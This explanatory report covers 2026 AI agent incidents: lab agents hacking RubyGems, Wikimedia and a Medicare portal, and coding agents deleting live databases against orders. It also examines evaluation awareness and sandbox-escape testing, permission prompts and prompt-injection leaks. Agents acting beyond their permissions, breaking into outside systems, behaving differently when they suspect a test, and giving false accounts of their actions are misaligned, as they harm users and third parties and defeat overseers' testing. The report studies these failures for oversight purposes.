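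OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the team's observation in May and the discovery on 19 July. The period included the alert of 27 June, but the agreed scope didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked. The investigators spent six days at the company, took no payment and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they couldn't vouch for it.

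They also couldn't question the experimental model that had led the attack. To get through so much text, they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in the model's analysis, suspect that it described the attackers too charitably, and can't rule out that it lied to them. They checked samples by hand, and the main numbers come from a large set of messages, so their account of what the agents did is probably right in outline. But it provides almost no independent evidence about why people were slow to react.

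### Four places in two days

The first note on OpenAI's internal message board dates from 12 May. Around the same time, agents that OpenAI was training on other tasks were leaving traces on public websites, which outsiders didn't piece together until the autumn.

On 4 September, four independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis (websites that anyone can edit) to trade answers to a test. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes thousands of messages over several weeks. The first test edits date from 11 May. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also used one abandoned German wiki to share tips on how to cheat. Volunteers found twelve more sites within days, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

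As Fortune (2026) pointed out, these agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Having permission also made them harder to catch than agents in an offline test. When agents are supposed to browse, a message to another agent is one web request among millions, and nobody is left on an abandoned wiki to complain.

RubyGems, a public site for sharing software written in the Ruby language, does have staff, and they suspended new registrations when somebody flooded the site with malicious packages on 11 and 12 May. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* covered the attack that week but did not mention a culprit. Four months later, three of the four wiki researchers linked it to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they fetched files with the same tricks as the wiki agents. *OpenAI agents attacked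 RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at 2,000 packages and includes OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) says the company was still investigating the report on 15 September.

The tasks may well have been benign. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites, which looks like research. But OpenAI's reply describes the tasks it assigned rather than the agents' actions, which RubyGems had to deal with.

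*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. A third possibility is that OpenAI didn't look for the attack. Its investigation in the summer concentrated on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one because it covered too few runs.

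The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records after the wiki report. By 7 October it had announced that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database. The edits apparently began on 12 May. So within two days in May, agents that OpenAI had trained, or probably trained, left traces on an internal OpenAI service, a public wiki, RubyGems and Wikipedia. Each outside organisation could see only the activity on its own systems. Only OpenAI had records of all the agents, but the evidence was spread over many training runs.

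### From discovery to disclosure

The Medicare case also began with an ordinary task. In June, an OpenAI agent doing health research got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this on 24 September, Australian time. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

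*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems. His view is in the headline of Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. But the government may share some of the blame. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra too.

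Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later described new monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately when a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. This suggests that in June staff had no such system, or a much weaker one.

| Case | When it happened | Who found out, and when | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
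| Public wikis | From 11 May, for weeks | Outside researchers, by early September | Researchers' report, 4 September |
| RubyGems | 11–12 May | RubyGems at once; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI in September | Attack on 12 May; link to OpenAI by 12 September |
| Wikimedia | From 12 May | Wikimedia, after the wiki report | Wikimedia, by 7 October |
| Medicare | June | OpenAI, by September | Australian government, 24 September |
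| Google's break-ins | May | Google, by July | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Visa forms | Date unclear | Anthropic, by October | Anthropic, 9 October |

The lab told the public first in only one of these seven cases. On 9 October, Anthropic described what its agents had done on several websites, without naming them. According to Willison's collection of posts, the New York Times then learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

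Google's delay was in disclosure. It knew by July about Gemini's break-ins during Irregular's tests, but confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised that the companies were real. This reasoning has some merit, because serious incidents would be harder to spot if labs announced every minor one, and a company that has suffered a break-in may prefer a private warning.

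Organisations often start looking for incidents only after another organisation has disclosed one. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's announcement in July, and Wikimedia searched its records because of the report on the wikis. A lab that keeps a harmless incident to itself may delay the discovery of a harmful one elsewhere. In Google's case the effect was probably small, since three other labs had disclosed similar incidents by early August.

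RubyGems had more to lose from silence. The agents that attacked it in May tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw in the site. It isn't clear whether they succeeded, and RubyGems didn't fix the flaw until more than two months later.

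## How can developers not know what their own model will do?

Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and practice tasks rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what the training has produced. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, acknowledge that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. A developer can test honestly and still be wrong about a model, and longer testing removes only some of the reasons for such mistakes.

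### A test score is a minimum

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking exercises and has decided to add stronger safeguards if the model can solve at least 30. With a plain prompt and one attempt at each exercise, it solves 8. A tester gives it a command line so it can run its code and read error messages, and it solves 19. Another tester rewrites the prompt after noticing that the model tends to give up early, and it solves 27. Then the team allows ten attempts at each exercise, and the model solves 41.

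The numbers are invented, but this is what elicitation involves. The model was the same throughout, but a team that stopped at 27 would have released it without the stronger safeguards, even though every figure in its test report would have been true. Even 41 is only the most this team got out of the model, and someone with better tools or more computing time may get more.

Extra attempts matter a lot in hacking, because a successful break-in is easy to recognise. If a model has a 10% chance of solving an exercise each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is:

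1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If a model only occasionally succeeds at a task, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker can leave the model trying overnight. Even repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, because a model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Large gains after training are not new. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and a little further training. It measured each gain by how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same result by training a bigger model. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in computing power, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase.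 Those figures come from much weaker models, so they may not apply to today's.

In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) reports that finding the limit would have required harder tasks, and that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR concluded that the model was roughly in line with past progress and probably couldn't reliably run a research project of several weeks by itself. That may well be right, but it is partly extrapolated from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

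The software around a model can also lower its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked on scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. But the teams also had serious practical difficulties, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Better software might therefore improve the results without any change to the model.

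Some developers try to measure how dangerous an attacker could make their model. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them further to find out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and that their comments changed the training. OpenAI asked them to review the work instead of repeating it because few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat it. This kind of test probably gives the best available estimate of the worst case, though an attacker with a better method could still exceed it.

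A score can also be too high if the model cheats. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its ability tests, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. One hacking test was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Anyone who looked only at the score would have seen that the model failed, but not how it behaves when it can't succeed.

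### The situation that nobody had tested

Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before release, but its audits did not show what Mythos 5 and the other models would do in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and could not be solved within its rules.

Even afterwards, Anthropic was too quick to explain the behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real targets it attacked were part of a simulation. In September it softened that claim. Some of the models had certainly written that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

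To test how much the stated belief mattered, researchers used reruns like those of the Opus 4.7 transcript. They restarted each model partway through with the evidence edited, leaving some copies unchanged for comparison. When a model continued for several steps, another Claude model made up the replies from the systems the first model contacted, and a grading model counted how often the harmful action happened again.

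If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should stop it. If that evidence changes what the model writes but not what it does, the stated belief is a poor explanation for the attack.

Adding signs of a real website raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Stating outright that the site was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading its harmful package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

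Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%). Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

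The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but that may have been luck. When researchers re-ran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

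The July explanation did not fit Opus 4.7. When researchers questioned it at points during the attack, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to get into the system. When they asked who had given that permission, it always admitted that it had none. It raised the question in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

Each rerun in these experiments starts in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, so the model may partly be continuing what it had started. AI graders also did most of the counting. Anthropic therefore trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. It has also studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely than the other three models.

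### How much the scenario matters

Anthropic also built simulations that recreated parts of the summer's incidents from the beginning. In a hacking exercise that could only be solved by breaking the rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Other simulations gave a model ordinary coding tasks that it couldn't finish without escaping its sandbox, or recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

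| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Attacks on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who replicated only the Hugging Face attack would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs, but a developer who tested only for sandbox escapes would have given it a perfect score. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication, but by Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

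Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact rates. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often models in real use face an impossible task and unclear rules. Whenever the newer models did serious harm, they had correctly written that they were in a simulation.

That last point is less reassuring in light of a separate investigation by AISI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public project. They found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour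 in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

AISI's paper came out on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training is one possible reason, but the newer models may also be quicker to detect tests.

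### When the model suspects a test

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, UK AISI tested it and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes these results in a wider set.

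This makes good test results harder to interpret. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new model used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

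A simple model shows how much could be hidden behind the 3.1%. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Let *s* be how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *u* how often it misbehaves in the rest. The test measures the average:

measured rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

If the model also suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios, and always behaved well when it did, all the misbehaviour would come from the other 4% of runs, and *u* would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. This is the most alarming reading, not an estimate. AISI's 96% figure comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't.

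Anthropic's own measure of test awareness is lower. The company looks in a model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test influenced a particular choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If *a* is 43%, *u* can be at most about 5%. So the same reassuring score could hide a serious problem or hardly any, depending on how often awareness changes what the model does. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for offering little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even its direction.

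A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the testing group Apollo Research, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, however, models seemed more willing to do harm when they concluded that their surroundings were fake. These findings are compatible, and a single test can produce both effects. A model that suspects someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is playing a hacking game may decide that nobody can get hurt.

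Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 both behaved perfectly when they suspected a test, and equally badly when they didn't, awareness could explain all of it only if the share of runs in which the model suspected nothing fell more than twelvefold. So some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

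A model can learn to notice tests even if its developers don't train it to. OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities. Hobbhahn reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model.

A lower rate can also be misleading. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have written its suspicions down less often. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching them. Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,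 with no written working, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Wondering whether a situation is a test is presumably much easier, so a model could probably do that without writing it down too.

### Short tests and early use

Irregular usually had two or three days to test a model, but the length of each run matters too. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, at around action 70, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. By action 250 the rate had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the harmful package, at around action 1,400. Testers who stopped after a hundred actions would have seen a model that was fairly candid about the danger. Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of steps.

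Outside testers often have to work with an early version and limited information. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch on 9 November, which left Anthropic time to act on them. But METR tested an early snapshot, and only for its ability to do AI research, so the results are weak evidence of how the finished model would behave with an open internet connection. METR called its June evaluation of Mythos 5 "preliminary" and wrote that a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

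*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI had recently paused its highest-risk hacking tests, though that may not have been the reason. The US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release on 26 June, and it went live on 9 July, so anything testers discovered in those 13 days came after the official approval. OpenAI's description of its outside testing programme explains what access testers get but doesn't set a minimum period.

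Meanwhile, staff may already be using the model for real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that "during prerelease testing" the models helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such use can reveal problems that an artificial test would miss, but it also gives the model access to real systems while other people are still finding out how it behaves.

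Early use can also influence which model a company releases. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises meant to teach it limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable.

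Anthropic now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic built that test only after the incidents. When it chose between the versions, staff could easily see that one was more pleasant to use, while the difference in safety looked like random variation.

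### What more testing can't fix

More testing would have fixed much of this. A developer can pay for better elicitation, extend the runs and include impossible tasks. Anthropic has now added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its regular tests. More runs also catch rarer behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, 150 runs have a 1.5% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs, or 300,000 hours at ten hours each. Labs can run thousands of copies at once, so the main obstacle is cost.

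Repeating a test doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way after 100 runs and about 0.3 after 10,000. The extra runs give the developer a much more precise estimate of how the model behaves in that test, but if it behaves differently in real use, they don't reduce that difference.

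More realistic tests would help, up to a point. Anthropic's simulations included model-written messages presented as coming from people, which may have revealed that the situation was a test. Anthropic expects that models may eventually do things too sophisticated for any test to simulate convincingly. Hobbhahn warns that training models not to notice tests may only make their awareness harder to see. Tests before release also can't cover every tool or technique that people will later add to the model.

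Developers still rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie deployment to risk thresholds, and that the companies use evaluations to judge whether a model has crossed one. The thresholds can also be vague. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result in its biology exercise would have triggered stronger measures. He thinks most of the company's decisions turn out well, but isn't convinced its method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

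## What access do users give AI agents, and what do they understand?

Users often give AI agents more access than they realise, and many rely on an instruction such as "ask me first" to limit what an agent does with it. AI labs employ people to test their models, but a programmer, a small company or someone with a crowded inbox usually decides what to connect to an agent while busy with other work, and does little or no testing. None of the four accidents below involved an attacker, and each agent was working on a task someone had given it.

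### Orders that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent had access to the app's database, which held business executives' contact details. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and expected the agent to obey, but it deleted the database. The Stack reported that he asked how anyone could use such a tool for real work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

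The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He didn't blame the customer. He announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Until then, the freeze had apparently been only an instruction in the conversation, with no setting to enforce it.

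Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, knew far more about AI than most users. In February 2026, she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue then connected her main inbox and told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

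Yue had tested the agent first, but the real inbox was much larger, which may have mattered. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. When a session gets too long for the model, the software around it shortens the conversation and can lose the user's instructions. Instructions were lost this way in 28 of the reports. In 38, the model still had the instructions but did not follow them.

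Yue had given the agent the ability to delete emails but asked it not to delete any yet. If the account had let the agent read emails but not delete them, they would have been safe even if the agent had lost or ignored her request.

### Permissions that nobody had checked

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and affected a cost-management service in parts of mainland China.

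Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, so the engineers had some reason to feel protected. But Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon blamed the AWS outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", in a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. It also called the AI tool's involvement a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in at least two outages, engineers had let an agent work without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

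The disagreement continued in March. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody had removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The wide permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions might well have tried a smaller repair first.

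PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command.

The agent had been working in staging, a copy of a system where programmers test changes. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. The company rebuilt what it could by hand before eventually getting the data back.

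Crane blamed the hosting company, Railway, more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he complained that Railway let one command delete a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued tokens with very broad permissions. These complaints are reasonable, but the token was also within the agent's reach, much like the old administrator account the bookkeeper had forgotten.

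Afterwards, the agent produced what Crane calls a "written confession", listing the safety rules it had broken. But asking an agent is a poor way to find out what it did. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself, and Replit's agent had been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

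### How well do people understand their agents?

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals who use agents and then surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, although 63% had sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The interviewees were less confident. Almost half described their understanding as partial or absent, and one could follow "only observable things", such as the agent's output.

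Most of these people learn what an agent has done by checking its work during the task or afterwards. This is a sensible way to catch a badly written program, but it doesn't help much once the agent has deleted a database or leaked a password.

Respondents also described strict limits on access. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. But such limits are easier to set in a survey than to keep when an agent stops halfway through a task and requests access.

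### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking a risky step. Phones used permission requests long before agents did. Salerno and colleagues cite research on Android phones, including a 2012 study by Felt and others, that found people paid limited attention to the requests and often didn't understand them. Research on security warnings has also found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

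AI agents ask for permission far more often than phones do. A session can produce hundreds of permission prompts, and reading 200 of them at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour. One of the programmers interviewed complained that having to click something every few seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them.

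An experiment in the August article gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to want prompts to look ineffective, since it was replacing them by default with an automatic check. The low figure may exaggerate the problem. Still, nearly half of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed believed they read prompts carefully. Even if they are much better at it than the testers, many of them probably miss things.

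Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said they did this, and 36% said so for using the internet or connected tools. The sample wasn't representative, and the respondents were describing their own habits.

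Among programmers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without properly checking it, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers have long experience reviewing code, but a command can delete or leak a file without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The survey suggests that publicising accidents won't be enough to make people read prompts, though it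 can't show that knowledge makes people less careful.

Anthropic reports that users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with the prompts turned off altogether. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new to the product, and in more than 40% by their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and this kind of supervision works when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach. It doesn't work when the user can't step in in time, as when Crane had only nine seconds to react and Yue wasn't in the room where she could stop the agent.

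### When people do read the prompt

Users can read an approval prompt in full and still not know what they are allowing. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, a request to run an installation script gives the script's name, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

Describing an agent's actions in plain language solves only part of the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel, with every action described in ordinary words. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks.

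One group approved or refused each action individually. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). The table shows how often each group approved the seven extra actions when asked about them.

| Action outside the task | Asked about every action | Asked because of their own rule |
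|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for people who were asked every time. The first group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action. In a third group, an AI model screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the user. That group blocked 54%.

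The comparison between the columns is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts and couldn't refuse them. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after the first, fully random round. Approving an extra action can be reasonable, since someone might welcome a call to the airport, and nobody in the simulation could lose real money or files. But more than a third of the people asked about every action allowed a timesheet to be permanently deleted, which seems unnecessary for planning a trip.

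All three groups felt they had a high degree of control. A user who has just clicked "allow" eighteen times may assume that being asked for permission means they are protected.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

An agent can leak private information if it has three things at once:

- access to private data, such as the firm's accounts;
- exposure to text from strangers, such as web pages or incoming emails;
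- a way to send information out.

Simon Willison calls this combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". It is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which a stranger's text contains hidden instructions for the agent to find private data and send it to the person who wrote them. This kind of leak can't happen if any one of the three is missing.

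Suppose the bookkeeper lets the agent read the accounts, which seems safe because the agent can't change them. In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant this kind of read-only access than other permissions. A month after granting it, the bookkeeper also lets the agent browse the web to look up tax rules. Each request is reasonable, and neither prompt refers to the other. But with both permissions, the agent can read the private accounts, take in text written by strangers on web pages, and send information out through the browser.

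The number of routes for a leak is roughly the number of private sources, times the number of places where strangers can write, times the number of ways to send data out. After the second permission, the bookkeeper has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route. An email account adds one to each number, because it holds private messages, receives text from anyone and can send messages. Adding one gives the bookkeeper 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. An email account alone provides all three, so some users grant the whole combination with a single click.

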